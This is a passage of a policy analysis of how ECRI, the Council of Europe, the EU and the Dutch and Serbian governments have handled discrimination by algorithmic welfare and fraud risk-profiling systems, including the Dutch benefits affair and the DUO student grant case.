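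Even if the statement is true for the whole period, it doesn't show that Roma recipients fared worse than others. Roma are heavily overrepresented among recipients, so any cut affects many of them. If 60% of recipients were Roma, and 10% of both Roma and other recipients lost their assistance, 60% of those who lost it would be Roma. Establishing a difference would require comparing the rates at which Roma and other recipients lost assistance, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared parents of foreign and Dutch descent.

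Amnesty's interviews cannot fill this gap. Amnesty spoke to 21 recipients who had lost support after the law took effect, 15 of them Roma. A group chosen in this way can show how people lose assistance but not how often, and it includes nobody whose support the registry correctly left in place. Amnesty also interviewed four social workers and reviewed the case files of five people who had appealed, which allow a check on what recipients said. In Mirjana's case, Amnesty had the complete documents and stood by its account when the ministry disputed it.

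The interviews give good reasons to expect a greater effect on Roma. Almost 70% of Roma who work do so informally, for example by collecting recyclables, and such earnings are small and irregular. Unregistered car sales leave cars they no longer own listed as assets in their records. Those with little schooling or no fixed address will find it harder to correct errors in a database or appeal within 15 days.

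Amnesty therefore wrote that the registry "may" amount to indirect discrimination, and called for a review of the flagged cases to find out whether its results were discriminatory. Such a review is the right test, and could settle much of the dispute if it recorded ethnicity where recipients agreed to give it and established which notifications were wrong. Sesar asked Serbia only to pause the registry until the authorities had assessed the risks and put safeguards in place.

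### Follow-up by ECRI and the European Union

ECRI did not make its recommendation on the registry (paragraph 99) a priority. Its two priority recommendations for Serbia were a law on same-sex partnerships (paragraph 30) and a study of hate speech (paragraph 45). ECRI was due to follow up on these two by June 2026, but Serbia does not have to report on the registry until the next full cycle.

The same limit applies to Bosnia and Herzegovina, which also received recommendations in 2024. The Sarajevo Times, in *ECRI* (2026), reported on 1 November that ECRI had published its conclusions on the recommendations it had chosen for priority follow-up. The article described continuing ethnic divisions in schools and discrimination in the electoral system.

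Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, and the European Commission reports on its progress every year. According to the A 11 Initiative, the Commission used its 2025 report to call on Serbia to respond to ECRI's recommendation and revise the registry, with transparent algorithms, effective legal remedies and strong oversight. These demands closely follow paragraph 99. They carry more weight coming from the Commission, because Serbia wants to join the EU and ECRI has no comparable leverage.

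The Commission's support does not add independent evidence of harm, because the Commission drew on a submission from the A 11 Initiative, whose earlier work ECRI had also used. The organisation now says that nearly 60,000 people lost assistance over three years and blames the algorithm. Like the earlier totals, this figure is weak evidence of harm from the registry unless it separates the registry's effect from other causes.

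### Automation in ECRI's wider work

ECRI does not examine welfare automation in every state. Its sixth-cycle reports all cover three topics (equality and access to rights, hate speech and violence, and integration), and each adds topics specific to the country. For Serbia, these were the registry and the situation of people displaced from Ukraine. If a country report does not mention benefit checks, it therefore does not follow that ECRI found them acceptable.

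Serbia's government worked with Denmark on the registry and copied parts of the Danish system, including the automatic comparison of records. According to Amnesty International, Denmark also uses artificial intelligence to predict possible fraud from extensive data on recipients, their relatives and sometimes their former partners. In this respect, the Danish system is closer to the Dutch risk classification model than to the Serbian registry.

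ECRI still usually discusses profiling in relation to policing. In its annual report for 2024, it treated profiling as a law enforcement matter, although a seminar it held in 2025 included a panel on algorithmic bias.

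## The Dutch report of March 2026 and the response to it

ECRI published its sixth report on the Netherlands on 3 March 2026, more than five years after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair. ECRI (2026) examined the affair for the first time, in a chapter on racial and other discriminatory profiling by public officials. The report covers events up to 3 July 2025.

ECRI was "seriously concerned" about the risk profiling systems of various Dutch agencies. It wrote that others had reported to it that these systems discriminated, and cited the Data Protection Authority and Amnesty International, but did not assert this itself. Such caution suits a body that does not investigate, but it was hardly needed for the two cases ECRI described, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had established a presumption of discrimination in one and the government had admitted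 discrimination in the other. ECRI gave no figures for other agencies, so the claim about them depends on how reliable its sources are.

ECRI was less cautious when it wrote that "race", ethnicity and citizenship had been among the criteria in various systems. It did not specify which systems used which criterion, although this matters legally. Under guidance that the Institute revised in January 2025, authorities may not use race in risk profiling at all, and they may not use citizenship to profile people by race or ethnicity. If a profile uses neutral data but disadvantages the same people, the authority can still try to justify it.

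### ECRI's account of the benefits affair

ECRI called the tax authority's software an "algorithmic decision-making system" for detecting fraud. The risk classification model only selected applications for officials to check, and it had learned from incorrect applications, which are not necessarily fraudulent. Calling it a decision-making system is still defensible in a broad sense. Xenidis's study for the Council of Europe, *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2025), uses "automated decision-making" for systems that support a human decision as well as those that replace it.

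The next sentence of ECRI's account is more misleading, because it moves straight from the software to the parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused, as if the software had led directly to the accusations. ECRI did not mention the strict recovery rules, the "intent or gross negligence" label or the investigations in which officials themselves looked up nationalities. But it cited the Institute's statistical study and recorded that the highest administrative court had apologised to parents for failing to protect them.

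A footnote in ECRI's report lists nationality as a risk factor in the system. But ECRI also reported that people with a Caribbean or Surinamese background were the most affected, and the nationality indicator cannot have raised their scores because they were Dutch citizens.

According to ECRI, the authorities acknowledged in 2022 that the tax authority's discriminatory risk profiles were related to institutional racism. The actual admission was narrower and concerned the FSV fraud database, not the model.

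### The student grant case

ECRI's other example was the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which administers Dutch student grants. DUO used an algorithmic risk profile to look for abuse of the grant for students who live away from their parents. The system was more likely to flag students with a migration background as "high risk", and DUO was more likely to investigate them.

After outside researchers published evidence of this in 2024, the government apologised for a system that had indirectly discriminated against these students. That November, the Data Protection Authority announced that it had found DUO's approach to fraud discriminatory and illegal.

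The word "indirectly" is important because, if a system's criteria look neutral, reviewers can find the problem only by comparing how often it selects different groups. The tax authority's scorecard, by contrast, contained an explicit nationality indicator, which a reviewer could find and remove.

ECRI welcomed the government's "swift action to redress the harms", but did not report any amounts or how many students had received anything. It also did not list the indicators in the profile or the selection rates. Its account therefore establishes that DUO discriminated, but readers cannot judge from it how severe the discrimination was or whether the redress was adequate.

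ECRI also praised DUO for helping to test a tool that agencies can use to check their own services for discrimination. The tool came from the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body the government set up in 2022, partly because of the benefits affair.

### Safeguards and the Court of Audit's findings

ECRI credited the Netherlands with several general safeguards. In 2021, the government produced guidelines on preventing discrimination in the design of systems, and a method for assessing an algorithm's impact on fundamental rights. In 2023, both became part of an algorithm framework that gives agencies an overview of the most important standards. All government departments agreed in 2022 to carry out human rights impact assessments for high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Data Protection Authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since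 2023.

The government also opened a public algorithm register in 2022. It contained 965 algorithms by June 2025, but registration was still voluntary when ECRI visited in 2024. It is unclear what share of the agencies' algorithms the register covers, because nobody knows how many they use in total.

ECRI contrasted this with an October 2024 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance. The court found that agencies did not know whether many of their AI systems worked as intended and had not assessed the opportunities and risks of more than half of these systems. It also found an incentive to play down risks.

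These findings do not prove that departments broke their 2022 agreement, which covered only high-risk systems. But an agency that has not assessed a system cannot know whether it is high-risk, and one that classifies its own systems can avoid extra work by choosing a lower-risk category. ECRI concluded that the authorities should "step up their efforts".

### What ECRI recommended

ECRI made 15 recommendations to the Netherlands. The last, in paragraph 125, asks the authorities to take further action on four points.

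ECRI said that authorities should use algorithmic systems only where this is "appropriate". Before building a system, an agency would have to consider whether to profile people at all. ECRI did not define "appropriate" or say who should decide. It could have referred to the proportionality test in its 2007 guidance on policing. That test would have required the tax authority to compare its model with less invasive methods such as random checks.

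ECRI asked for "adequate transparency" without specifying for whom. A public register helps journalists and researchers, but a parent or student needs to know that software selected her and why, and an auditor needs the data and the code.

It also asked for "meaningful human oversight", which it did not define either. Officials made the decisions in the benefits affair too, although they could not see why the model had selected a case. Showing them the reasons would have helped, but an official who sees only the selected files cannot tell whether the system selects some groups more often than others. If it selects one group five times as often as another, handling every file fairly does not change that ratio. Someone has to compare the groups, which usually requires data on origin. The recommendation does not mention such comparisons, whereas ECRI's recommendation to Serbia at least referred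 to bias in training data.

ECRI recommended that the authorities have "clear accountability and responsibility frameworks". At a minimum, someone must be answerable when a system discriminates, even if one organisation supplied the data, another built the software and a third acted on the results. ECRI did not say who should be answerable, or what should happen to an agency that ignores its duties.

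People should have effective and accessible remedies for discrimination by algorithmic systems. To use them, people must find out that they were selected and have a body that can hear their complaint. The Institute told ECRI that in 2022 it had received more than 800 complaints about unilateral government acts and could not deal with them. ECRI left open what someone should receive if an agency selected her unfairly for a check but then paid her benefit in full.

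In the same report, ECRI supported extending the General Equal Treatment Act to all unilateral government acts, which would let the Institute handle such complaints. It did so in a paragraph on equality bodies and, unlike in 2019, did not make the extension a formal recommendation.

ECRI's two priority recommendations are for a law against unnecessary surgery on intersex children (paragraph 38) and a system for recording police stops (paragraph 117). It will review both by March 2028, but may not review its recommendation on algorithms until its next full report.

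### The Committee of Ministers' recommendation

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* on 4 March 2026, the day after ECRI published its report. The recommendation's fifth paragraph lists almost the same aims as ECRI, in nearly the same words: appropriate use, transparency with meaningful human oversight, clear accountability and effective remedies.

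The most likely explanation is that ECRI drew on the draft. According to an *Explanatory Memorandum* on the EU's position, two Council of Europe committees expected to endorse the draft on 18–20 November 2025, about two weeks before ECRI adopted its report.

The Committee of Ministers went on to give details that ECRI left out. It recommended that:

- authorities and companies assess the human rights impact of a system before using it and repeatedly afterwards
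- states consider giving equality bodies the right to obtain information about AI systems and test them
- states apply or consider rules that shift the burden of proof, notably where an organisation has allegedly done nothing to prevent bias
- states consider collective legal action for victims
- states assess, where relevant, whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

These points would make ECRI's four aims much easier to check. A right to test systems, for instance, would let the Institute look for unequal selection before hundreds of people complain.

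The Committee of Ministers' recommendation is no more binding than ECRI's, however, and many of its provisions recommend only that states "consider" something. It also applies to AI systems, while ECRI referred more broadly to algorithmic systems. As Xenidis noted, some rule-based systems are too simple to count as AI but can still discriminate. A risk profile with a few fixed criteria might therefore fall outside the Committee of Ministers' recommendation but within ECRI's.

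### The government's reply

The Dutch government first answered in a viewpoint appended to ECRI's report. Parliament wanted a fuller response before a debate on 1 April 2026. The interior minister, Heerma, declined in *Aanbieding ECRI rapport* (2026) because he wanted to consult civil society organisations first, but he promised the response before the summer.

The response appeared on 29 June. In the covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the minister wrote that ECRI's recommendations were not legally binding but that the cabinet saw it as its task to follow them as far as possible. Nine organisations, including Amnesty and Controle Alt Delete, had sent comments. The cabinet's detailed response is in an annex, *Specifieke reactie op de aanbevelingen*.

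| Measure | Viewpoint in ECRI's report | Response of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm framework | To become a standard that independent auditors can check | Still in development |
| Impact assessments for risky systems outside the EU's AI Act | Ministry studying whether to make them mandatory | Ministry studying whether to make them "more binding" |
| Algorithm register | All high-risk AI systems published; risk profiling to follow by the end of 2026 | Same deadline, with exceptions; no compulsory register for now |
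| Discrimination protocol | Developed in 2025 as a recommended measure | Available to agencies |
| General Equal Treatment Act | Extension to all unilateral government acts will strengthen protection | Draft bill planned for consultation in the first half of 2027 |

Only the protocol was complete by June. It sets out how agencies that suspect an algorithm discriminates should limit the damage, inform the people affected, handle their claims and put things right. The protocol addresses part of what ECRI wanted on accountability and remedies, but agencies are not obliged to follow it.

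The change from "mandatory" to "more binding" impact assessments suggests a retreat. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not cover every risk profiling system, so without a national requirement, agencies could keep using some of them without any assessment.

The register may remain incomplete even if departments meet their deadline, because agencies will not register tools they do not think of as risk profiling. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the interior ministry's letter to parliament of 12 June, discusses a study of automated risk selection by public service agencies. The researchers thought that agencies might not recognise all their risk selection tools as such, because it is hard to tell where ordinary selection ends and profiling begins.

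The same study shows that practice fell short of ECRI's aims. The agencies told the researchers that an employee always examined a selected file before making a decision, and the ministry accepted this as meaningful human intervention. However, testing for bias was not yet routine, and decisions did not mention that software had selected the file. The study was small and relied on the agencies' own accounts, so it cannot establish how common these problems are.

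In October 2024, the Data Protection Authority set clearer conditions than ECRI later did. It said agencies should investigate possible discrimination before using a selection tool and test for it periodically afterwards. Legal consequences should follow only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection should have no other significant effects on people. If a decision follows, the person should be able to find out about the selection.

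The ministry wants to make these conditions concrete. It is helping to develop methods for testing for bias and is examining when agencies may use sensitive data in those tests. It is also considering whether to change general administrative law so that people can better understand and challenge decisions made with the help of algorithms. It promised parliament an update in October 2026.

The extension of the General Equal Treatment Act would help complainants most. The interior ministry wants it to cover both formal decisions and officials' conduct, so that people could take complaints about either to the Institute. Section 7a already covers race in benefits cases, where the change would presumably extend coverage to selection by citizenship. But a draft in 2027 would come eight years after ECRI first recommended the extension, and parliament would still have to pass it. Agencies also might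 not follow the Institute's opinions. The share of opinions that led to action fell from 88% in 2021 to 68% in 2023.

The cabinet was less forthcoming about police stops, although ECRI had made them a priority. It mentioned revised police guidelines, training with virtual reality headsets and a survey of the public every two years. It did not agree to record stops, citing 2016 research from which the government had concluded that stop forms did too little against ethnic profiling, and repeating its objection to the paperwork. Better training may reduce profiling, but without records of stops ECRI will find it hard to tell in 2028 whether it has.

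### The call to stop data-driven profiling

In May 2026, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went much further than ECRI. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), it advised the government to stop its current data-driven profiling of citizens and limit the further spread of such profiling. It recommended that agencies check people at random or check everyone instead.

The government had asked the commission only whether banning the use of ethnicity in fighting fraud was possible and desirable. The commission examined profiling as a whole because apparently neutral variables can also discriminate, as in the student grant case. It argued that the law does not limit profiling enough, and that models trained on past enforcement repeat its inequalities. Several agencies may also select the same people, so the burden accumulates even if each system looks acceptable by itself.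 The commission described the algorithm register as incomplete and dependent on agencies' choices.

ECRI accepted that algorithmic systems could be useful and asked for safeguards. The commission disagreed with this approach because it thought the risk of discrimination was too great without fundamental changes. It said that if the government continued profiling, the government would have to prove that this had no direct or indirect discriminatory effects.

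The NL Times article *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards were in place. The commission's own summary sets no time limit. The commission's final report in June again recommended ending the profiling of citizens, according to NL Times' *State Commission* (2026).

Random checks give everyone the same chance of selection, but they can be less efficient than profiling. Suppose 2% of grants are wrong. An agency that checks 1,000 at random will find about 20 wrong grants. If it uses a profile that triples the success rate, it will find about 60 with the same number of checks. It would need 3,000 random checks to find that many.

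ECRI's word "appropriate" leaves open whether this gain justifies an unequal burden. An agency can judge that only if it knows how large the gain is, which requires some random checks for comparison. The State Commission found that evidence of added value was often missing. The missing evidence is a strong argument against relying on profiling by default, but not against a system that has been shown to have a large benefit and has passed a test for discrimination. Random checks also would not have protected parents from the strict recovery rules.

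On 10 June, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed that parliament ask the government to carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling. Two days later, the interior ministry called risk selection essential for agencies that handle very large numbers of files, but acknowledged that discrimination was an inherent risk. The cabinet said it took the commission's concerns "extremely seriously" and promised a separate response.
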